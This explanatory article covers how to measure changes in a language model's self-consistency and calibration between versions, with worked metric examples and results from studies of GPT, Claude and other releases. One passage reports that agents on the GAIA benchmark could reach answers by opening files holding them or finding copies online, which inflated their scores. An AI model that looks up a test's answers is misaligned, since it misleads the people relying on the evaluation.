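Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could and left reasoning models at their providers' defaults, so part of any difference between reasoning models and the others may be due to the settings. With such a model, the only option is to measure the variation at the default. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) did this for GPT-5 with three runs on 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs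 for 10 of the requirements.

Testing both versions at temperature zero can hide a drop in self-consistency, as can taking a majority vote, because the most likely answer may stay the same while its probability falls. Developers should test at the temperature their product uses.

Errors in extracting answers can look like inconsistency. If a new version starts writing "Answer: (b)" instead of "b", the old extraction program may find no answer in some replies. In experiments by Bartsch and colleagues, 97.6% of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers were in a usable form, but only 94.8% of gpt-4's. A developer has to decide how to count the unusable answers. Leaving them out may remove the hardest questions, while counting "no answer" as an answer makes two failures look like agreement.

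Even published figures can contain such errors. Atil and colleagues report that for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the misspellings task without worked examples, the full text matched on 97.2% of questions and the extracted answer on 95.6%. Identical texts should always yield identical answers, so at least one figure must be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their extraction program relied on many hand-written rules.

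Caching can make a model look more consistent than it is. If a service stores its replies and returns the stored one when the same question is asked again, ten identical answers may come from a single run of the model. Pinhanez and colleagues used only models they could run on their own organisation's machines, partly to rule this out. Developers sometimes add such a cache deliberately. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests caching to make programs that call a language model repeatable, after finding that GPT-4.1's output still varied at temperature zero. Developers whose own software has a cache need to switch it off before testing.

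## Measuring calibration before and after an update

To measure calibration, a developer needs the same answer key used to measure accuracy, plus a confidence figure for every answer. That figure can come from three sources, which require different amounts of computation and often give different numbers for the same answer.

### Token probability

Token confidence takes no extra work to collect if the provider returns the token probabilities, but multiplying them penalises long answers. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, an answer of three tokens scores 73% and an answer of twenty tokens scores 12%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by taking the geometric mean, the Lth root of the product for an answer of L tokens, so both answers score 90%. Other researchers keep the plain product, so token confidence from two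 papers may not be comparable.

Token confidence is the probability of a particular wording. Suppose a model writes "31 January" 60% of the time and "January 31" 35% of the time. Its token confidence in "31 January" is about 60%, although it gives that date 95% of the time.

### Stated confidence

Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents only after the task was finished, with the whole conversation in view. The agents had to consider whether they had run into errors or skipped steps, then reply with only a number from 0 to 100. If the researchers' software couldn't parse the reply, it estimated the confidence from the number of errors during the run.

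Asking for a numerical confidence estimate makes each request about 1.7 times as expensive, according to Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. Their tasks had very short answers, so the relative increase is probably smaller when the model writes a long reply.

The bigger problem is that models output very few distinct confidence values. When Qwen3-32B classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight values, and it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. A developer who wanted 97.9% accuracy could get it by discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers. To reach 98%, they would have to discard 39.7%, because there was no confidence cut-off between those two points.

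Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "9" as the first digit but gave "9" a probability of 80% and "8" a probability of 20%, the first digit contributes 88 points instead of 90. This method produced 630 different values on the film reviews, but it barely changed calibration (average ECE over four datasets was 0.234 instead of 0.235). It also only works if the provider returns token probabilities.

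Small models also tend to state very high confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 confidence figures from five models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 of the figures were 90 or higher. The researchers also let the models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. But the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a similar finding for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or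 not they were right.

### Agreement among samples

The agreement method works with any model, but it takes more compute as the number of samples rises. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four samples, Ghosh and colleagues used ten, and Yeh and colleagues used twenty. A developer who has just measured self-consistency already has the samples and needs only an answer key to measure calibration too.

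When confidence is measured as the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, four samples allow only values of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Small samples also exaggerate this share, which makes the model look more confident than it is. At temperatures near zero, almost every answer gets a confidence of 100%.

Researchers disagree about how good this signal is. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on factual questions and mathematics. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the opposite on classification tasks. This may be partly because they took fewer samples, and partly because a model choosing from a short list of labels may pick the same wrong label every time.

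### Why the three signals disagree

Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem in writing and concludes that the answer is 18. The token probability of "18" at that point is close to 100%, because the written working has already determined the answer. If the model attempts the problem ten separate times, it might answer 18 only six times, which is 60% agreement. When asked how confident it is, it might write "95%", as it does for most questions. All three figures describe real properties of the model, but at most one can match its accuracy on such problems.

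Ghosh and colleagues found almost no relationship between stated confidence and the other signals they tested. The rank correlation was 0.086, where 1 means that two signals rank the answers identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on a hard multiple-choice test, where the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probability for the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

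A claim that an update made a model overconfident is therefore incomplete without saying which confidence signal was measured. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users, and most software that acts on a model's output, see only the text. For them, stated confidence matters most, even if the token probabilities are better calibrated.

### Scoring two versions on 1,000 questions

Suppose an old and a new version each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Each version uses only two levels of confidence:

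| Version | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Old | 57.5% | 400 | 230 | 57.5% |
| New | 95% | 900 | 740 | 82.2% |
| New | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If group b holds n_b of the N answers:

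ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The old version has no gap in either group, so its ECE is 0. The new version has a gap of 12.8 points in a group that holds 90% of its answers and no gap in the other, so its ECE is 0.115.

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports positive calibration error, which is the same sum taken only over groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. In this example it equals ECE, at 0 for the old version and 0.115 for the new one. But if an update changed a model from 10 points underconfident in every group to 10 points overconfident, ECE would stay at 0.10, while positive calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.10.

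The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The old version has 30 wrong answers at 95% confidence and the new one has 160, which is the main reason the score rises from 0.126 to 0.170.

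Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts, a method that goes back to a 1973 paper on weather forecasting. With a for overall accuracy:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + a(1 − a)

- Calibration error is Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)², which resembles ECE but squares the gaps.
- Discrimination is Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − a)². It is large if some groups are right much more often than others, so that confidence helps to tell good answers from bad ones.
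- The last term depends only on accuracy, so it can't change if accuracy stays the same. At 80% accuracy it is 0.16.

The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, as they do here, and approximate otherwise.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, there are 160,000 pairs. For the old version, the right answer has higher confidence in 96,900 pairs and ties in 56,200, so AUROC is (96,900 + 28,100) / 160,000, or 0.78. For the new version, it is higher in 29,600 pairs and ties in 120,800, so AUROC is 0.56.

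| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 91.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.115 |
| Positive calibration error | 0 | 0.115 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.170 |
| – calibration error | 0 | 0.015 |
| – discrimination | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| – term fixed by accuracy | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.56 |

About two thirds of the rise in the Brier score comes from lost discrimination and a third from overconfidence. A developer could remove the overconfidence by reading every "95%" from the new version as 82%. ECE would return to 0, but the Brier score would still be 0.156 and AUROC 0.56, because the new version gives most of its wrong answers the same confidence as most of its right ones. Without this correction, the new version's Brier score is worse than the 0.160 that someone would get by ignoring its confidence and assuming 80% for every answer.

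Models often output the same few confidence numbers, so ties need care. The formula for AUROC that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence. In this example, it gives 0.61 for the old version and 0.19 for the new one, which would make the new version look far worse than chance.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found a similar problem with another measure of discrimination, the area under a curve that plots a model's accuracy as the developer discards more of its least confident answers. Agreement among four samples ranked first among five methods when they joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps. They recommend steps because straight lines count results at cut-offs that don't exist.

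### How ECE can mislead

ECE depends on how the developer groups the answers. Suppose a version gives 500 answers at 82% confidence, of which 92% are right, and 500 at 88% confidence, of which 78% are right. If the groups are ten points wide, all the answers fall into the 80% to 90% group. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is 0. If the groups are five points wide, the two sets of answers fall into separate groups, each with a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.10.

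Differences in practice are usually smaller. Ghosh and colleagues report one signal whose ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used ten groups instead of fifteen. When Kim and Kang switched between several ways of estimating ECE, the gap between stated and token confidence changed by no more than 0.027 on average.

ECE also depends on the number of questions. Even a perfectly calibrated version will show some error, because chance puts its accuracy slightly above or below its confidence in each group, and ECE counts both as errors. The old version in the example would have an average ECE of about 0.01 on 1,000 fresh questions and about 0.04 on 100, and more groups would raise it further. A developer should therefore use the same questions and groups for both versions. Kim and Kang also recommend reporting an uncertainty range for the difference between two scores, which a developer can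 find by recomputing the difference on many random redraws of the questions.

ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rose, as Ma, Wen and colleagues warn. If a model states 95% confidence for every answer and an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05, although the model is no better at recognising its own mistakes. Positive calibration error falls by the same amount, so it has the same problem, but AUROC stays at 0.5.

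Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still carry almost no information about which answers are correct. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068, both with ten groups), but agreement had twice the discrimination (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After recalibration, the stated figures mostly stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like those of a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. A developer who looked only at ECE could mistake an update that moved confidence toward this pattern for an improvement.

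### Changes in the prompt and in what the provider returns

Kim and Kang tested how much the measuring procedure matters. They took answers from all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets, and kept the answers, stated confidence and grading fixed while changing the prompt used to compute each answer's token probability. That probability averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

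This moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original difference of 0.304, and in 8 of the 20 combinations it reversed which signal was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. A developer who rewrites the instructions for a new version may therefore produce a large change in measured calibration that has little to do with the update. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang also found the shift in four larger ones.

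Stated confidence is just as sensitive to how the developer asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, they should have ranked the questions in roughly the same order. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.6, but the correlations were 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07.

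A new version may also lack the token probabilities that the old one supplied, as is the case for anyone moving to GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the old version's token confidence with the new version's stated confidence shows almost nothing about the update, because the two signals can be dozens of points apart within a single model. To compare the versions on the same signal, the developer has to collect stated confidence or repeated samples from the old version before the provider retires it.

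### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key make a good model look overconfident. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. About 40 of the 800 right answers from the old version in the example are then marked wrong. If none of its wrong answers matches an error in the key, its measured accuracy falls to 76%. Its average confidence is still 80%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.04. The effect is larger for better models, because errors in the key mostly affect right answers.

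The same errors in the answer key can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose an old version is right 80% of the time but states 76% confidence in every answer, and an update raises the stated confidence to 80% without changing accuracy. With the faulty key, both versions appear to be right 76% of the time, so the old one looks perfectly calibrated and the new one looks overconfident by 4 points. The developer would conclude that the update had damaged calibration when it had corrected it.

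Rabanser and colleagues saw how faulty grading affected results on τ-bench, which tests agents with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' scores on all 50 tasks with their scores on the 26 sound ones, accuracy was higher on the sound tasks, and calibration improved the most noticeably of all the reliability measures. Calibration improved for almost all the agents, though with only 26 tasks, the size of the improvement for any one agent is uncertain.

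Consistency did not improve reliably in the same comparison. The formula for outcome consistency would predict this, because a wrong key turns five successes into five failures, which are equally consistent.

Grading software can also mark correct answers wrong when the key is right. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors. In all five, the software had marked a correct answer to a mathematics problem wrong because of its formatting. If a new version of a model formats its answers differently from the old one, such errors will affect the two versions unequally. A developer can catch many of them by reading the answers that the new version gave with high confidence and the software marked wrong, where errors in the key are also most likely to turn up.

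## What comparisons of successive releases have found

Ma and colleagues compared five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, and were among the first to claim that an update had changed a model's self-consistency but not its accuracy. Later studies cover much newer models, and some also measure calibration, but very few compare two versions with equal accuracy.

### A silent update in 2023

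Ma and colleagues asked the models to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. They used 1,000 comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform, and 174 discussions from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. They tried four prompts on each set: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a longer instruction explaining what counts as toxic, and a short instruction with two labelled examples. They measured accuracy at a temperature of 0. For self-consistency, they asked for each label 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated the entropy of the answers.

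Two of the models, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, were successive snapshots behind the alias gpt-3.5-turbo. Ma and colleagues concluded that the two had comparable accuracy but the newer one was much less self-consistent. The table averages their accuracy figures over the four prompts. The entropy is for texts whose label didn't change between versions.

| Model | Released | Accuracy, Civil Comments | Entropy | Accuracy, GitHub | Entropy |
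|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 76.8% | 0.137 | 82.3% | 0.227 |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 88.7% | 0.010 | 65.7% | 0.018 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 79.0% | 0.006 | 82.3% | 0.026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | 78.0% | 0.025 | 82.9% | 0.063 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 69.0% | 0.078 | 74.9% | 0.258 |

From March to June 2023, average accuracy changed by a point or less on both sets of texts, but entropy quadrupled on Civil Comments and more than doubled on GitHub. Entropy also rose on the texts whose label did flip, in one case from 0.015 to 0.267.

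Most of these entropies are very low, so the June model was still highly self-consistent on texts whose label didn't flip. If every unstable comment got one stray label in 20, the Civil Comments figures would mean that 2% to 3% of the comments were unstable in March and 9% to 13% in June, depending on the base of the logarithm the researchers used.

The claim of equal accuracy holds only for the average over the four prompts. On Civil Comments, accuracy fell 9.6 points with the short instruction placed first and rose about 4 points with the prompt that included examples. It rose 0.2 and 1.3 points with the other two prompts, so they would make the fairest comparison. But Ma and colleagues published entropy only as an average over all four prompts, and most of the lost consistency may have come from the prompt whose accuracy fell.

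Accuracy is also a poor measure of quality on Civil Comments because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. Always answering "non-toxic" would have been 95.9% accurate, while the best of the 20 combinations of model and prompt reached 93.8%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the update also affected calibration, making the model "less self-consistent (or over-confident)". They didn't compute a calibration score, and if confidence is measured by agreement among answers, the two descriptions imply opposite changes in confidence. By that measure, the March model was already overconfident, because it labeled the GitHub discussions almost the same way every time but was right only 82% of the time. The June model's answers agreed with each other a little less often and were right about as often, which probably brought its confidence slightly closer to its accuracy.

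They also describe the March model as apparently the most self-consistent of the five, but text-davinci-003 has lower entropy in four of the six columns of their table, which separate flipped from unflipped texts on each dataset. On GitHub, this very consistent model was right about 66% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "non-toxic".

The same data contain a bigger change in self-consistency at equal average accuracy. On GitHub, text-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 both averaged 82.3% accuracy, but the older model was much less consistent, with almost nine times the entropy. Here too, accuracy on individual prompts differed, by up to 7.5 points.

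### Flipped answers

An update can also replace one consistent answer with another. A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Ma and colleagues treated every pair of their models as a possible update, and on average 10.9% of predictions were negative flips. Negative flips usually occurred even when accuracy rose. From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, for example, accuracy on Civil Comments with the longer instruction rose by 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the previously correct labels became wrong.

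The researchers expected most negative flips to involve texts on which a model was unsure. Flipped texts did have higher entropy on average, but 63.8% of the negative flips involved texts with an entropy of zero, meaning that all 20 labels matched. A model that gives a different label 3% of the time will still produce 20 matching labels in more than half of such tests, so zero entropy doesn't prove that a model always gives the same label. Even so, high self-consistency before an update didn't guarantee that the answer would stay the same afterward.

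Flips can also be concentrated in one kind of text. In the GitHub set, 90% of the negative flips were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the discussions. For a moderator, missing a toxic discussion is very different from wrongly flagging a harmless one, though both errors lower accuracy equally.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their best-known result is that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The study is good evidence that models changed a great deal under the same name, but because accuracy changed, this result can't show what happens to consistency or calibration when accuracy stays the same.

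### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues cover a much longer period. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two agent benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps, such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to the 26 tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its own confidence afterward.

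Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but outcome consistency improved only a little. Calibration, the agents' ability to estimate how often they succeed overall, improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, their ability to recognise which tasks they will fail, improved on τ-bench but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA.

The properties changed unevenly between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The scores come from four Princeton pages: the *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The calibration score is 1 minus ECE, so higher is better.

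| | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded at GAIA tasks nearly twice as often as GPT-5.2, but it was hardly more consistent. After correction for the small number of runs, two attempts at the same GAIA task had different outcomes about 26% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 25% with GPT-5.5. On τ-bench, the rate of different outcomes fell from 13% to 11%.

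Even the small gain on τ-bench may be due to higher accuracy. At the two models' accuracy levels, the lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.35 for GPT-5.5. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which allows for the difference in accuracy, was about 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.67 for GPT-5.5, with the same correction for the number of runs. With only 26 tasks, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5.5 was more consistent once accuracy is taken into account.

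GPT-5.5 was less sensitive to rewording than GPT-5.2. When the researchers rewrote the GAIA tasks in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, GPT-5.2 kept 73% of its normal accuracy and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. A developer who tested only reworded prompts would have seen reliability clearly improve and missed the lack of progress on repeated prompts.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less consistent than smaller ones because they know more ways to solve a task. The agents' actions partly fit this explanation. Across repeated runs, agents chose similar kinds of action, such as searching or opening a file, but in different orders. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using the same mix of actions and 0.53 for using the same sequence.

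On the most difficult GAIA questions, some agents were less consistent than on easier ones, while others were more consistent, probably because they failed every time. An update that lets a model occasionally solve such questions can therefore lower its outcome consistency. If a model goes from no successes in five runs of a task to two, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the new version.

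Frequent failure also helps explain why the weakest agent on the GAIA leaderboard, with 12.9% accuracy, has the same outcome consistency (0.84) as agents with 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% accuracy.

Results from the study's preprint shouldn't be compared with these newer ones. The researchers have since corrected the consistency formula and found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in three ways, as Princeton explains on its tracker. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some websites hosted copies of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer tends to be right on every run, which raises its accuracy and consistency. The researchers closed these routes and also fixed faults that had made agents fail, including one that broke every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

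### How much of the calibration gain comes from accuracy

Some of the improvement in calibration may only reflect higher accuracy, which reduces overconfidence by itself. An agent that stated 100% confidence after every task would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on GAIA is right 79.2% of the time and has a calibration score of 0.79, so it would have scored just as well by claiming certainty every time. By contrast, an agent with 12.9% accuracy scores 0.38, far better than the 0.13 it would get by claiming certainty.

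Higher accuracy could also explain GPT-5.5's better calibration on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe the agents on this benchmark as severely overconfident. If GPT-5.2 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 88%, 27 points above its accuracy. An agent with that average confidence and GPT-5.5's accuracy would be overconfident by only 8 points on average, and its calibration score could be as high as 0.92, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.89.

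The Brier score on τ-bench also improved between the two versions, from 0.305 to 0.156, partly because accuracy rose. About half of the drop comes from the term that depends only on accuracy, and the rest comes from better discrimination and a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. The rise in AUROC from 0.57 to 0.72 is stronger evidence that confidence became more useful, because higher accuracy alone doesn't raise AUROC.

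Some of the calibration gains in the study must still come from more realistic confidence. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has a calibration score of 0.88 with an accuracy of 62.8%, and one agent with 68.5% accuracy reaches 0.97. Agents that claimed near-certainty could not have scored so well at those levels of accuracy. Newer models are generally better calibrated, probably because their answers are more accurate and their confidence is more realistic, but the published averages don't separate the two effects.

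### A newer model with worse calibration

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in November 2025 and April 2026, are closer to equal in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues single out Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA and describe Opus 4.7 as the only model consistently underconfident there. Two agents on Princeton's GAIA leaderboard fit those descriptions, but their match to the two models is inferred from the scores, so the figures below are less certain than those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The τ-bench columns come from subtracting the GAIA scores from the averages over both benchmarks, and their decimal scores may be off by one or two hundredths.

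| | GAIA: Opus 4.5 | GAIA: Opus 4.7 | τ-bench: Opus 4.5 | τ-bench: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 73.3% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 5 points and outcome consistency didn't change, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 points to 24. If Opus 4.7 was underconfident at every level, its stated confidence averaged about 49% while it was right 73% of the time. If stated confidence had stayed the same, the rise in accuracy would normally account for only a small part of this gap.

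Opus 4.7's stated confidence was also less useful than Opus 4.5's for telling good answers from bad ones. Its Brier score on GAIA, where lower is better, was 0.27, compared with 0.16 for Opus 4.5. Assuming 73% confidence for every task would have scored about 0.20, which is better than using Opus 4.7's stated confidence. For Opus 4.5, replacing the stated confidence with a constant value would have worsened the score to about 0.22.

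On τ-bench, the same change of model seems to have improved calibration. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, or five more successes in 130 attempts, which a single task could produce by going from always failing to always succeeding. Consistency rose by 0.08, which two or three tasks could produce. The improvements on τ-bench may therefore be due to chance, while the drop in calibration on GAIA is much larger and comes from 165 tasks.

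The measuring procedure might have contributed to the GAIA result. The instructions for rating confidence included a question about whether the agents had verified their answer through multiple sources. A model that interpreted this question more literally could report lower confidence without being any worse at recognizing its mistakes. The lower discrimination is harder to explain this way, because lowering every rating by the same amount would not change the AUROC.

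### Agents with nearly equal accuracy

The rest of the GAIA leaderboard shows how much agents can differ at the same accuracy. These pairs are within about a point of each other:

| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A second agent | 34.4% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Agent A | 30.8% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
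| Agent B | 31.8% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agent C | 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Agent D | 26.3% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 and the agent below it are equally accurate and equally consistent, but GPT-5.2's confidence is 15 points closer to its accuracy on average. Agents A and B have almost the same calibration, but A is more consistent and much better at telling its successes from its failures. C scores better than D on every measure except accuracy.

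These are pairs of agents that happen to have similar accuracy, rather than an old version and its replacement. They are useful mainly because they show that, at least on GAIA, real models with similar accuracy can differ noticeably in consistency and calibration, as the arithmetic allows.

### Matching everything except accuracy

Even in a carefully controlled comparison, a change in accuracy can obscure whether consistency has changed. Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluation services, compared GPT-5.5 with its successor GPT-5.6 using the same tasks, tools, grading, simulated user, temperature and token limits. GPT-5.6 had a lower pass rate and was less reliable over repeated runs. A lower pass rate by itself makes repeated success less likely, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 was less consistent than its pass rate would predict.

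Toloka also points out that it collected the two sets of results at different times, so it can't rule out differences in the providers' hidden software. The result still held when the company removed any one subject area, but some of the uncertainty ranges included zero. This is a vendor's account of its own tests, so it is best treated as a reason to run an independent comparison.

### How few comparisons hold accuracy equal

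Only a few comparisons are between versions of a model with nearly equal accuracy. One is in the study of small models by Pinhanez and colleagues, mentioned earlier, where IBM's Granite became more consistent from version 3.0 to 3.1, mostly because it repeated the same wrong answers more often.

| Study | Versions | Accuracy | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | text-davinci-002 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, on GitHub | No change on average | Much higher | Not measured |
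| Ma and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to 0613 | Within a point on average | Lower | Not measured |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Granite 3.0 to 3.1, 8-billion-parameter base model, on MMLU-Redux | 1.6 points lower | Higher | Not measured |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Probably Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, on GAIA | 4.8 points higher | No change | Much worse |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Probably Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, on τ-bench | 4 points higher | Higher | Better |

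None of these studies was designed to compare versions at equal accuracy. Ma and colleagues studied whether prompts stop working after an update, and Rabanser and colleagues studied whether reliability had improved along with capability. The pairs with nearly equal accuracy were picked out afterward, which makes it more likely that some of the differences are due to chance. Consistency did not always change in the same direction, so these results give no basis for expecting a typical update to make a model more or less consistent. For calibration, there is only one such pair, and the two benchmarks give conflicting results.

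Benchmark results for a new release usually don't include calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine model reports, which cover open models such as DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 as well as commercial ones. They also found that later releases didn't continue the GPT-4 report's earlier practice of including calibration results.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, is one of the benchmarks that record models' confidence in their answers, and it reports calibration error alongside accuracy. These results help in comparing versions, but early models got nearly every question wrong, so rising accuracy can by itself remove much of the overconfidence.

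Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers leave calibration scores out of their reports by convention. Most of the benchmarks in the reports have answers that are clearly right or wrong, so a developer needs only to collect a confidence figure with each answer and add a column to the results. They want peer reviewers to treat a missing calibration score like a missing description of the training settings.

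A model's stated confidence depends heavily on the wording of the request, so calibration scores from two companies with different procedures might not be comparable. This is less of a problem when a company compares its own new model with the old one, because it can use the same questions and wording for both. The company also keeps access to the old version after customers lose it.

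## How training, compression and serving cause the shifts

Comparing commercial releases can show that a model's consistency or calibration changed, but rarely why, because providers change many things at once and publish few details. Researchers have learned more from open models, where they can change one step of training or compression and keep everything else the same. Serving, which means running a finished model for customers, is harder to study from outside.

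### Training on human preferences

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the usual penalty for bad predictions pushes it toward calibration. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually appears in the text. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30. If the model gives A a probability of 70% and B the remaining 30%, its average penalty is 0.61. If it gives A 98% and B 2%, the average rises to 1.19, because the penalty is very large on the 30 questions where the answer is B. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives A exactly 70%, which matches how often A is right.

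Preference training has a different goal. Human raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developer then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores. The developer usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. With the most common kind of penalty, the best balance follows a simple formula, in which β is the penalty's weight:

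new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

If A scores higher than B by three times β, the odds of A grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises from 70% to 98%. A was already the most likely answer, so accuracy at temperature zero stays at 70%. But the model now samples A almost every time, and its token probability for A is 28 points higher than its accuracy.

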